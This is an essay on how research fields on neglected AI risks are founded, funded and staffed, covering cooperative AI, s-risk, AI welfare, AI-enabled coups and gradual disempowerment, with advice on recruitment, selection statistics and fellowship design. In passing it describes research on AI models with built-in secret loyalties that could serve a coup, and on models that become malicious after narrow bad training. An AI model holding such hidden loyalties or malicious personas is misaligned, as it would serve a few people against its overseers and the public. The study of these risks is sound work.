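**Cooperative AI** had a definition, a paper and a funder within about two years. Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, wrote a first draft in August 2019 and finished the paper in December 2020 for a NeurIPS workshop. In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The foundation now attributes this commitment to Macroscopic Ventures. Its trustees include Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister.

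The foundation has since attracted other funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced grants of up to $1 million for research on the dangers of large numbers of interacting AI agents. The participation of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and ARIA, a British government research funder, is better evidence of outside interest than that of Google DeepMind, which employed most of the original paper's writers. The foundation expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026, so the call has yet to produce research. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the foundation also appointed its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute, who was due to start in October.

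S-risk research started with much less money. Volunteers founded the Center on Long-Term Risk in July 2013 and spent nothing that year. In 2014 it spent $28,422, according to its *Transparency* page. It later operated as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, before becoming an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its donors have included Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

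The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the centre's three current lines of research. The first is about how language models acquire malicious personas. The second is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave each of them at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would have gone. For instance, two AI systems might agree to simulate any fight and accept the simulated result, so that neither suffers the damage. This works only if neither becomes more willing to fight. The third is about when it is safe to intervene, since a well-meant measure could make s-risks worse.

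**AI welfare** gained a company's support almost at once. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) and hired Kyle Fish to work on the subject, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. Anthropic also had Eleos assess one of its models and gave some models a way to end distressing conversations. In 2025 the Digital Sentience Consortium, which the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy coordinates, issued the first large call for funding proposals on AI consciousness and moral status.

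By 2026, several organisations were working on the subject. Eleos was recruiting scientists to combine machine learning, cognitive science and philosophy of mind. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy was due to hold a summit in April, which *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) called the next major event in the field. Anthropic's researchers had published work on functional emotions in one of its models, meaning internal states that affect behaviour somewhat as emotions do. Researchers can study these states without deciding whether the model feels anything.

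Research on the **AI-enabled seizure of power** has a more recent founding text, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which identified three routes to a coup. Leaders of an institution could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into widely used models, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires. Forethought, the nonprofit that published the report, was already studying other questions about the arrival of very capable AI. It planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million on 16 if donors gave enough (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). Its staff also work on subjects such as space governance and the character of AI systems, so only some of that money goes to research on coups.

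The first large call for proposals on this risk came a year after the report. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) covered twelve areas, including autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI systems that follow the law. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year and offered separate funding for individuals who wanted to move into the subject. The call closed in July 2026.

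**Gradual disempowerment** takes its name from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It has the fewest institutions of the five, although other organisations have adopted parts of it. Researchers in Cape Town could choose it as a topic in a cooperative AI fellowship, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Longview's twelve areas include threats such as mass unemployment and governments that no longer depend on their citizens' taxes.

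| Risk | Founding text | First known funder | First institution | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between AI systems | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020 | Center on Emerging Risk Research | Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | joint fund of up to $10 million; first chief executive |
| S-risk | no single text found | none in 2013, when volunteers did the work | Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013 | small; rebuilding after departures |
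| AI welfare | *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, 2024 | Anthropic, which supported the report | Eleos AI Research | a nonprofit, a university centre and a company programme |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025 | not found | Forethought | a few small organisations; first large funding call |
| Gradual disempowerment | *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | not found | none devoted to it found | a topic within other programmes |

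These communities depend on overlapping groups of people and donors. Macroscopic Ventures supports both the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Jesse Clifton, who led the centre until January 2025, now makes grants for Macroscopic and is a trustee of the foundation. Longview coordinated the first large funding call on AI welfare, ran the one on power and recommends Forethought to donors. A few well-informed funders can start a field quickly because they don't need to persuade a committee of strangers. But if one of them changed its priorities, work on several neglected risks could lose funding at once, and ideas that these funders dislike have few other sources of support.

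### A new name or a place in an existing discipline

Researchers had studied cooperation between machines for decades before anyone called it cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues compared introducing the name to betting that useful conversations were not taking place. They thought researchers in different areas lacked a common goal, a common vocabulary and occasions to meet. They also preferred a name that stated the field's purpose to one like "game theory" or "multi-agent AI", which would describe its methods but not why its results matter.

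A name also gives donors something to fund and students something to look for. The history of cooperative AI seems to support this, since the foundation, its summer school and its doctoral fellowships all came after the name. But the name came with $15 million, and many of its promoters were already prominent researchers, so we can't tell from this case whether a name would help a group much without money or prominent researchers.

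A research community within an existing discipline has access to journals, jobs and people who already know the methods. Longview acknowledges that most of its twelve areas already have active research communities. Lawyers have long studied surveillance, for example, and military scholars have studied command and control. Longview wants them to take much more capable AI seriously without asking them to join a new discipline. It requires proposals to address a specific way AI could concentrate power, because otherwise it might fund work these scholars would have done anyway.

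Names can also become outdated. In its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation stated that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might need to change, because AI had advanced faster than it expected. In their 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues placed human control over machines largely outside their subject, but the 2026 joint fund already includes "oversight and control" of large populations of agents among its four research areas. Broadening the subject is reasonable when the technology changes, but it brings back the vagueness that Dafoe and colleagues had tried to avoid.

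S-risk researchers use that name when recruiting and fundraising but publish much of their work under other labels. The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to become malicious more generally. Other safety researchers could use that finding without accepting any argument about astronomical suffering. For a field whose name puts people off, the best approach is probably to use the name when explaining why researchers chose a question and to publish the results in the terms of the nearest discipline.

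### An independent institute or a university centre

An independent institute can begin with very little, as the Center on Long-Term Risk did, and can study questions that few university departments would hire for. The centre works partly on acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about what the other would do. An institute can also hire people without the usual qualifications, work across disciplines and drop a project when circumstances change. Forethought, for instance, plans to hand its research on military command structures to organisations better placed to pursue it.

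This freedom comes with insecurity. When Forethought published its appeal, it had enough money to last until mid-December 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk had to cut its budget in 2023 after a funding shortfall. A few resignations can also stop an activity altogether in a group this small. The center lost its executive director in January 2025 and its new research director that August, and although it continued its research, it had to neglect building a wider community.

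A university centre can award degrees and give young researchers a post that other employers recognise, which matters if they doubt the field will last. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded a university centre with its first major grant, giving $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The Center on Emerging Risk Research added $3 million. The lab could then recruit postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students through an established computer science department.

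The starting grants for this eight-person group totaled less than Forethought plans to spend in 2026. This suggests that a modest grant can support several people for years if a professor already wants to do the research. It doesn't prove that universities are cheaper for the same work, because doctoral students earn less than experienced researchers and need more supervision.

The disadvantage is that a discipline influences which questions its members ask. Conitzer's lab aims to develop game theory suited to advanced AI agents, a natural project for a computer scientist who works on game theory. The lab would be unlikely to study how courts should treat a contract between two AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that academics may call a result important because it matters within their own field, and that several groups sometimes race to solve a problem that one of them would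 have solved anyway.

AI welfare has a third kind of institution, a programme inside a company. Anthropic's researchers can study models that outsiders cannot inspect, and the company can act on their findings without waiting for a law. But their employer has a financial interest in the answer. If training harmed a model, the remedy might be very expensive, so critics would have reason to doubt a finding that it did not. An outside assessment such as Eleos's helps reduce that doubt only if the assessors can publish unwelcome results and don't depend on the company for access or money.

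The choice of first institution therefore depends largely on what the field needs first. If its questions suit an existing method and a respected professor wants to work on them, a university lab is a good start. This fits Frickel and Gross's view that new movements need high-status scholars. If no department would accept the questions, or companies need advice within months, an institute is the better choice, and its founders can look for academic partners later. A foundation with its own endowment can quickly fund both, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's early history shows, but few founders will have that option.

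### Technical work first or public argument first

Drexler's campaign for nanotechnology is a warning against seeking publicity before doing technical work. Early claims are also often wrong, and they are hard to withdraw once they have been argued in public. Doing the technical work first gives sceptical scientists results to examine, rather than only the advocates' fears. Early publicity also attracts people before there are enough mentors or projects for them.

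Cooperative AI roughly followed this order. Its founders presented their ideas at a machine-learning conference and then to scientists in *Nature*, and the foundation spent much of its early effort on researchers. This was possible partly because nobody was campaigning against cooperation between machines and no government had to act immediately.

People who study the seizure of power have less time and need others to act. Longview thinks it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps towards an extreme concentration of power could occur within five years. Only companies and governments can introduce many of the safeguards, so Davidson and colleagues included recommendations in their report instead of waiting for years of technical research. Their argument created demand for technical work, and Forethought then planned to help other researchers find ways to detect secret loyalties.

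Longview warns that research on power could become politicised or backfire, and it refuses to fund partisan proposals. Some technical safeguards are also open to misuse. For example, a system that monitors how companies train their models might reveal a secret loyalty, but a government could also use it to control what companies train. Advocates of a safeguard should therefore state publicly who would operate it and who would check the operator.

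The public debate about AI welfare started before the science was ready. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, claimed in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of consciousness in present systems. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI consciousness, replied that the research Suleyman had cited found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Both statements could be true, but a newspaper reader might think one had to be false. Meanwhile, some chatbot users had become convinced that their chatbot was conscious or even divine. If researchers stayed silent, they would leave the discussion to the people who were most confident.

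Eleos includes credible communication among its five research priorities, alongside practical interventions and standard tests of welfare. Policy has moved ahead of the science in one respect, because the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act includes risks to non-human welfare among those companies should consider, as advocates recommended during its consultations. Nobody has to believe that AI systems are conscious to accept this clause. Advocates for a young field can reasonably ask for measures like this, which make sense under several answers to the field's main question, and wait for evidence before making stronger claims.

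Researchers can also publish too little. Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on when to intervene remains private, as was the research behind some of its recent articles. The centre has reason to be cautious because it studies threats and bargaining failures that someone might exploit. But outsiders cannot correct or extend work they haven't seen, and newcomers cannot learn from it. Researchers who keep some results private could at least publish the questions behind them, with a few harmless examples.

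### How an agenda fails to spread

An agenda has failed to spread if only the people who wrote it use it. An organisation that employs researchers to follow its own agenda can find this hard to notice, because it will always have papers to point to. Suppose 30 papers (an invented figure) address an agenda's questions, with 14 produced by its writers and 11 by their staff and grantees. Only the remaining five are independent evidence that others find the questions useful. Work by grantees still has value, particularly where one or two donors fund almost everyone, but it may stop when the grants end.

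The Center on Long-Term Risk is hard to judge by this test. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have followed up the research on emergent misalignment. Anthropic has also tested inoculation prompting, a technique the centre helped to develop for controlling what models learn from bad examples. These findings have clearly spread, but researchers can study malicious models as an ordinary safety problem without any interest in s-risks, and McAleese still listed only the centre under that heading. The centre has more influence than its size suggests, but a community of one organisation could disappear if that organisation closed.

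Research on AI-enabled coups has begun to spread beyond its first institution, Forethought. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* describes how Formation Research is recruiting a founding team to study one of the three dangers in Forethought's report, and hopes to build auditing tools that other organisations can use. By choosing this question, a second organisation has judged for itself that it is worth several years of work. The EuroSafeAI writer names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main groups in the field, with perhaps only a dozen people working on the problem full time.

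Founders can make this more likely by leaving some of the best questions to others. An institute that keeps the most promising projects for its own staff gives outsiders little reason to join. Forethought's plan to hand over its military research is encouraging for that reason, although the recipients will need their own funding and staff.

Gradual disempowerment has the opposite problem. Several programmes include it, and the EuroSafeAI post links to a list of concrete research projects, so the idea has spread well beyond the people who named it. But nobody seems to have the job of revising its agenda, finding mentors or noticing which questions nobody has studied. Until someone does, the subject will depend on organisations with other priorities choosing to keep including it.

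## Finding and selecting people

A subject with no organisation of its own, such as gradual disempowerment, must attract people who could easily work on something else. The most detailed evidence on what brings people into work on catastrophic risks comes from Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, which Asya Bergal reported in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Her team at Coefficient funds field-building and gave away over $150 million in 2025, so she was partly assessing its grants.

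### What people named as influences

The team asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Some were employees of AI companies and nonprofits, and others were promising people at the start of their careers. They had no list to choose from and could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. Bergal's table covers 329 responses, and 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. These are some of the answers:

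| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Global Challenges Project workshops | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| An online course in AI safety | 5 | 2% |

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of the university groups belonged to it.

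Bergal concedes that the answers may be skewed. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have made them think of Coefficient's grantees. The team also sorted the answers into categories by hand and somewhat subjectively.

The table also doesn't show how many people each programme reached without any effect. Suppose that university groups had reached 8,000 students and the Global Challenges Project's workshops had reached 140 people (both figures are invented). About one student in 100 would then have named their group, while about one workshop participant in 20 would have named the workshop. This comparison would still be unfair to the groups, because people who travel to a workshop are usually already keen.

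A table like Bergal's counts each influence a person names as one mention, even though people depended on these influences to different degrees. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, told Bergal that knowing people in Oxford who thought about AI safety may have made her seriously interested in it six months sooner. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and he believes the organization "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS.

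The data are also old, mainly describing influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism. Bergal thinks newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. MATS was new in those years and BlueDot's courses were much smaller, so the table probably understates what courses and fellowships contribute in 2026. Two organisations that respondents named, the FTX Future Fund and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, have since closed. No one appears to have published a comparable survey of people working on AI risk more recently. A new programme can collect better evidence with little effort by asking all its applicants how they heard of the subject and what they would otherwise be doing.

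### Where to look when there are few jobs

Bergal's basic argument for recruitment is that someone who brings an equally talented friend into the field almost doubles their own lifetime contribution and spends little time doing so. This assumes that the friend can find work there. If a subject had five openings a year, for example, and a campaign persuaded 500 people to look for jobs in it, nearly all of them would fail to find one. A small field therefore needs ways to reach a few suitable people, especially those who could bring their own funding or found an organisation.

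**Student groups** reach people before they have chosen a career. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, started out with seven to ten Harvard students who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. Older members later pressed him to apply for training programmes, and he thinks he would have been much less likely to apply without them. A neglected risk seldom needs its own student groups, because existing ones can add a session on it. Kairos supports many such groups, so one good discussion guide on AI-enabled coups could reach students at dozens of universities.

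The drawback is that students may take years to become useful. In the discussion under Bergal's essay, one commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who started working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research. Another replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of starting. The first commenter accepted that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. If the worry is right, it counts against recruiting first-year students for laboratory work on AI welfare, but much less against recruiting them to study how governments could prevent a coup.

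**Courses** reach people who have no group nearby, including those who already have jobs, and an online course can take hundreds at once. A lawyer or army officer might take an evening course on the concentration of power but would not join a student society. Organisers can also use written exercises to see who understands the material and keeps going. But a large course can produce far more interested people than a small field can employ, so its organisers should be frank about the number of jobs.

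**In-person workshops** reach fewer people but seem to affect them more. Bergal reports that events can make a sizeable difference without being exceptionally good, whereas most writing finds few readers. She speculates that people with an abstract interest begin to seriously consider a career change when they meet others at the same stage. Max Nadeau, who now assesses technical grants at Coefficient, expected to spend three days in the San Francisco area for a workshop in 2022. He stayed six weeks, after someone he met there offered him a job teaching on a course run by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Bergal says she hand-picked her examples, so they don't show how often workshops have this effect.

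**Personal invitations** can reach people who would never apply. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI risk, told Bergal that approaches from established people mattered to him because they suggested he had something to contribute. 80,000 Hours introduced Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, to several researchers, some of whom he already knew but had lacked the initiative to contact. An inviter can also describe a particular vacancy, which avoids raising the hopes of people for whom there is no place. But people mostly invite those they already know. If a field's first five members are philosophers from two universities, they will probably invite more philosophers from the same places.

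**Writing** reaches strangers at almost no cost per reader. In the 2023 table, six authors received 101 mentions in total, more than university groups did, although one respondent could name several authors. But these six are among the most successful writers on the subject, and Bergal warns that most people who write about it should not expect a large audience.

A widely read post may also reach the wrong people. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* (2026) describes the calls that followed one such post about AI safety. Its author had hoped to direct people to suitable programmes, but spent many of the calls introducing them to the field, and concluded that a form to fill in beforehand would have helped. Bergal acknowledges that popular writing can also misrepresent a field's ideas.

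When there are few jobs working on a risk, personal invitations and small workshops are probably the best way to start recruiting. At a weekend workshop for fifteen people, each participant can talk at length with the field's few researchers, who learn which participants they would like to supervise. Organisers can find some participants through an open application, or by adding sessions to existing courses and groups, so that they don't choose only from their own friends.

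Small personal grants can partly make up for the shortage of jobs. Hobbhahn told Bergal that grants early in his career removed his worries about money and stability, and encouraged him because someone else had judged him worth the risk. Established academics need even less support because they already have salaries, but recruiting them raises other problems.

### How much selection can achieve

AI safety programmes reject nearly everyone who applies. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant's log, yeedrag (2025) puts MATS's acceptance rate at around 5–8%. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* guessed that acceptance rates had been roughly constant for two years because programmes had grown as fast as interest in them.

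A low acceptance rate says little about the quality of those admitted unless the selectors can predict who will do well. Suppose a programme scores its applicants and admits those with the highest scores. If we express both the scores and later performance in standard deviations from the average applicant, then:

average gain = correlation between score and later performance × average standardised score of those chosen

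The correlation is 0 if scores are useless and 1 if they predict performance perfectly. With a correlation of 0.3, applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean will later perform, on average, only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. The formula reduces the expected advantage of everyone the programme admits by the same proportion.

A hypothetical programme with 2,000 applicants and 100 places accepts 5% of applicants. If selection scores follow a bell curve, the top 5% score about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the correlation between scores and later performance is 0.3, those admitted will on average perform 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.62 standard deviations better than applicants chosen at random. A person at that level would outperform about 73% of all applicants. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 1.03 standard deviations, enough to outperform about 85%.

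These are useful gains, but the programme would still turn away most of its best applicants. Of the 100 applicants who would have performed best, it would admit about 14 at a correlation of 0.3 and about 24 at 0.5, compared with five under a lottery.

The formula also shows when it is worth attracting more applicants. If the programme had only 1,000 applicants for its 100 places, the average score of those chosen would be 1.75 instead of 2.06. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of applicants to 2,000 would raise average performance by only 0.09 standard deviations. Keeping 1,000 applicants but improving the test so that the correlation rose to 0.4 would raise it by about 0.18. A small field whose mentors read the applications themselves should usually improve its test before it advertises more widely, though it may still need to advertise if its present applicants all come from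 one discipline.

In practice the gain is often smaller, because the formula assumes everyone accepts their offer. A new fellowship on s-risks may lose its best candidates to MATS or an AI company, and then the people who arrive will have a lower average score than those it chose. Very small programmes also gain slightly less at the same acceptance rate. If a programme has one place for 20 applicants, its acceptance rate is also 5%, but the best applicant scores 1.87 on average.

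Selection also takes up applicants' time. One applicant, yeedrag, spent about 22 hours applying to MATS, including 13 on questions for particular research streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test, and received no offer. Most applicants presumably leave the process earlier, but if 2,000 people each spent five hours applying, that would total 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

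### Evidence on tests and interviews

Psychologists have measured how well different selection methods predict performance in ordinary jobs. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the existing meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), discussed the practical consequences and updated some estimates. The table shows the average correlations from this work beside the earlier estimates it revised. The last column applies the selection formula to the invented programme that accepts 5%.

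| Method | Estimate from 1998 | Revised estimate | Low-end value (about one setting in ten falls below it) | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.14 |

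In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation. On these figures, adding structure more than doubles the average gain, and it takes little extra work beyond writing the questions. A work sample is a piece of the job itself. For research on AI-enabled coups, applicants might spend two hours writing a memo on how a government could misuse a proposed safeguard.

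The earlier estimates were too high because reviewers adjusted too much for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high scores, those hired differ little in their scores, so scores correlate less with performance among them than they would among all applicants. Reviewers therefore adjusted the correlations upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had generally chosen by other means. Sackett and colleagues showed that restriction in those studies was usually slight, so the large adjustment exaggerated the results.

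Combining selection methods improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues considered every combination of five common predictors, including structured interviews and cognitive ability tests, and found an average correlation of 0.47. The worked example's 0.5 is therefore realistic for a good combination of methods, while 0.3 is closer to the correlation for a single work sample.

A research programme might do worse than these averages. Work samples and knowledge tests suit people who can already do the job, but many fellows are supposed to learn it during the programme. Sackett and colleagues could not establish whether structured interviews work equally well for inexperienced candidates. Most of the underlying studies also predate language models that can complete a take-home exercise. A programme can reduce this problem by asking applicants to explain and defend their work in an interview.

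Evidence from programmes closer to AI safety is weaker and less encouraging. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside analysed a student fellowship run by Yale's effective altruism group, which had long advised other groups to be selective. Interviewers had scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities. McCurdy and Woodside then ranked the admitted students by how involved they later became, from those who dropped out to those who went on to lead the group. In four cohorts from 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview results and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, none of which differed significantly from zero.

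The scores may have been better than this suggests. Each cohort had at most 17 people, too few for a correlation below about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Range restriction could also have hidden a real relationship. Commenters compared the study to looking for a link between height and pay among professional basketball players, all of whom are tall. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in two of the cohorts they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so range restriction could not explain everything. Their measure also favoured students who liked running a society, some of whom may have had little interest in research.

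A test looks less predictive when organisers see results only for the people they admitted. This effect, called range restriction, is much stronger in programmes that accept only 5% of applicants. If scores and performance had a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants, the correlation among the top 5% would be only about 0.12, and the organisers might abandon a useful test. To find out how well a test works, a programme can admit a few lower-scoring applicants at random and see how they do. This is easier in a cheap reading group than in a fellowship with few mentors.

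MATS does not appear to have published a study of how well its applications predict performance, but an unsigned 2026 analysis of its selection data suggests that applications predict mentors' ratings weakly. The analysis gives conflicting figures for the share of variation explained, 8–34% in one place and at most about 25% in another.

According to its published accounts, MATS put Nanda's prospective fellows through a month of remote training in the winter of 2023–24. The training ended in a short research project, and MATS used the results to help decide whom to accept. This long work sample also teaches the skills it tests, so it suits beginners better than a test of what they already know. However, it takes a month of applicants' time even if they are rejected, and it excludes people who cannot be away from a job for that long. A small field could run a shorter version over two weekends.

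A small programme also has to protect its mentors' time. Suppose 200 people apply to a fellowship on AI welfare (the figures are again invented). Reading each form for 10 minutes takes 33 hours. Marking work samples from the best 30 candidates, at half an hour each, takes another 15 hours. If two interviewers then spend an hour with each of the best 12, that adds 24 hours, for a total of 72. Marking work samples from all 200 applicants would take 100 hours before any interviews.

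### Screening for machine-learning skill

A test can predict performance well and still select the wrong people to work on a neglected risk. Critics of the large technical fellowships argue that selecting for coding test scores and machine-learning experience favours people who can run someone else's experiments. These criteria may exclude philosophers with a new way to think about AI welfare, lawyers who understand how coups succeed, or someone who would found an organisation the field lacks. Critics also worry that fellowships now attract people who mainly want well-paid jobs at AI companies and may have thought little about why AI could be dangerous.

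If coding skill were unrelated to the ability to find important questions, a coding test that one applicant in five passes would reject four-fifths of the people who are best at finding such questions. A programme that judged its fellows only by how well they ran experiments would not notice the loss.

The people who run these fellowships reply that mentors mostly ask for technical skill, because most of their projects are experiments. A fellow who can tell which questions matter but can't run the experiment will have little to show after three months. On this view, people can learn that judgement on the job by working with an experienced researcher. The reply also applies to some neglected risks, since studying secret loyalties requires people who can train models, as does much of the research on whether models have stable preferences.

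Both sides can be right about different jobs, so a programme's choice of mentors matters a great deal. At MATS, mentors set many of the requirements. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one part of the 2024 application in which 10 of 18 mentors set their own questions, some requiring answers of several hundred words. One mentor relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews.

MATS considers research diversity when it selects additional mentors, and in winter 2024–25 it sorted mentors into five broad tracks, including interpretability and governance. No track was specifically about AI welfare, s-risks or the seizure of power, although a broad track can include such projects. Researchers who want to bring different people into their field can therefore start by persuading a programme to accept one of them as a mentor and to select applicants with a test suited to that mentor's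 projects.

If a project needs both technical and other skills, it may be better to recruit two people than to look for one person with both. For example, a philosopher and an engineer could study AI welfare together, each chosen by a suitable test. This uses two places instead of one, so it makes sense only if people with both skills are scarce. Strict coding tests may also become harder to justify as AI systems do more of the programming, though fellows will still need enough technical knowledge to notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

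Some fields also need people who don't do research. Bergal thinks the best candidates to build programmes and organisations have some combination of entrepreneurial drive, social skills, operational ability and communication skills. A coding test measures none of these. Asking applicants to plan a small event, or to describe something they started and what went wrong, would be a more relevant test.

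### Turning people away

At a correlation of 0.3, the hypothetical programme rejects 86 of its 100 best applicants, so how it treats the people it rejects matters a good deal. Many of them will find another programme if the field is large, but if it has only one fellowship, they may conclude that there is no place for them in the field.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts programmes on a grid by how experienced applicants should be and whether the programme trains people for technical research, policy or general work. Its author filled in the grid with help from an AI model and says some placements are debatable. Even a rough version would let a small programme suggest alternatives to the applicants it rejects. For example, a promising philosopher who needs technical experience could join a general research programme first and return to AI welfare a year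 later.

The wording of a rejection also matters. According to a comment under Bergal's essay, Kairos has tried to steer some rejected applicants towards work that would suit them better, and to encourage others who might read too much into one decision. To do this, selectors must record whether they rejected someone for lack of ability or only for lack of a mentor. Organisers should tell the second group that they were good enough and contact them when another place opens.

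After their study, McCurdy and Woodside planned to accept everyone who met a basic standard, up to 30 students, because the group now had six people to lead discussions. They would guarantee a place in a later cohort to anyone else who met the standard and applied again. The group had made such offers before, and several students had accepted. A reading group can follow this policy because it can train new discussion leaders quickly, but a research fellowship can offer later places only if it finds more mentors.

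## Designing a research fellowship

The organisers of a research fellowship must find mentors, match fellows to them, make sure each fellow has a workable question, and plan for what comes afterwards. MATS is the best example to study because it has supported hundreds of fellows since late 2021 and has described its methods in unusual detail. A field with ten researchers can copy many of those methods, though not the programme's scale.

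MATS takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). Its *Summer 2026* describes the largest round so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A ten-week round began in September 2026, and a twelve-week round starts in January 2027. MATS offers fellows in the January round a $19,200 stipend, housing, food, travel and $24,000 for compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The compute budget matches the limit of $8,000 a month for non-technical tracks in MATS's announcement of the round, which allows up to $16,000 a month for technical tracks.

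On a fixed budget, a higher stipend means fewer fellows. MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour in summer 2023 to $30 in winter 2023–24, which let it fund about 18 more people. Most former fellows had said in a survey that they would have come for less. But the survey excluded people who had stayed away because of the pay, who may include parents and mid-career professionals. A small field might particularly want these people.

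### How MATS runs a round

MATS chooses its mentors first, then lets them judge which applicants could contribute to their projects. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the prospective mentors. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

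When choosing mentors for neglected subjects, MATS paid special attention to advisers who specialised in them. This helps a field such as s-risk research, because an adviser who has never worked on the subject may give a good mentor a middling score. But it also means that one or two specialists could decide which version of a field newcomers encounter. One reader objected that MATS's statistics about its advisers gave outsiders too little reason to trust the choices, and wanted the advisers' names.

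MATS judges returning mentors partly by their past fellows' ratings and careers. When it divides places among mentors, it also considers how much it would learn by supporting a line of research. This helps new subjects, since two fellows working on AI-enabled coups could show whether the subject has good short projects.

Applicants who pass the first stage apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Mentors rank the applicants and applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers. Suppose an AI welfare mentor and an interpretability mentor both put the same philosopher first. If the programme ignored her preferences, it might send her to the interpretability mentor, and the AI welfare stream would lose one of the few people who had applied because of that topic.

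Neel Nanda selects his fellows through a remote trial. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned a five-week trial for about 32 people, of whom about eight would continue to the twelve-week fellowship. The trial would therefore take about 160 person-weeks, compared with about 96 for the fellowship.

Streams differ in how fellows get their projects. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and leave the details to the fellows. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research, the mentor and fellow choose the project together. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's *Autumn 2026* lets fellows propose almost any project in the area but warns that he will not debug their code.

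The stream run by Anthropic's researchers has the most elaborate system for matching fellows with projects. The researchers present possible projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. In the second week each fellow joins a project, and the researcher who proposed it becomes the main mentor. The trial takes up a tenth of a ten-week programme, but it can save a fellow from discovering in week six that the experiment was never feasible.

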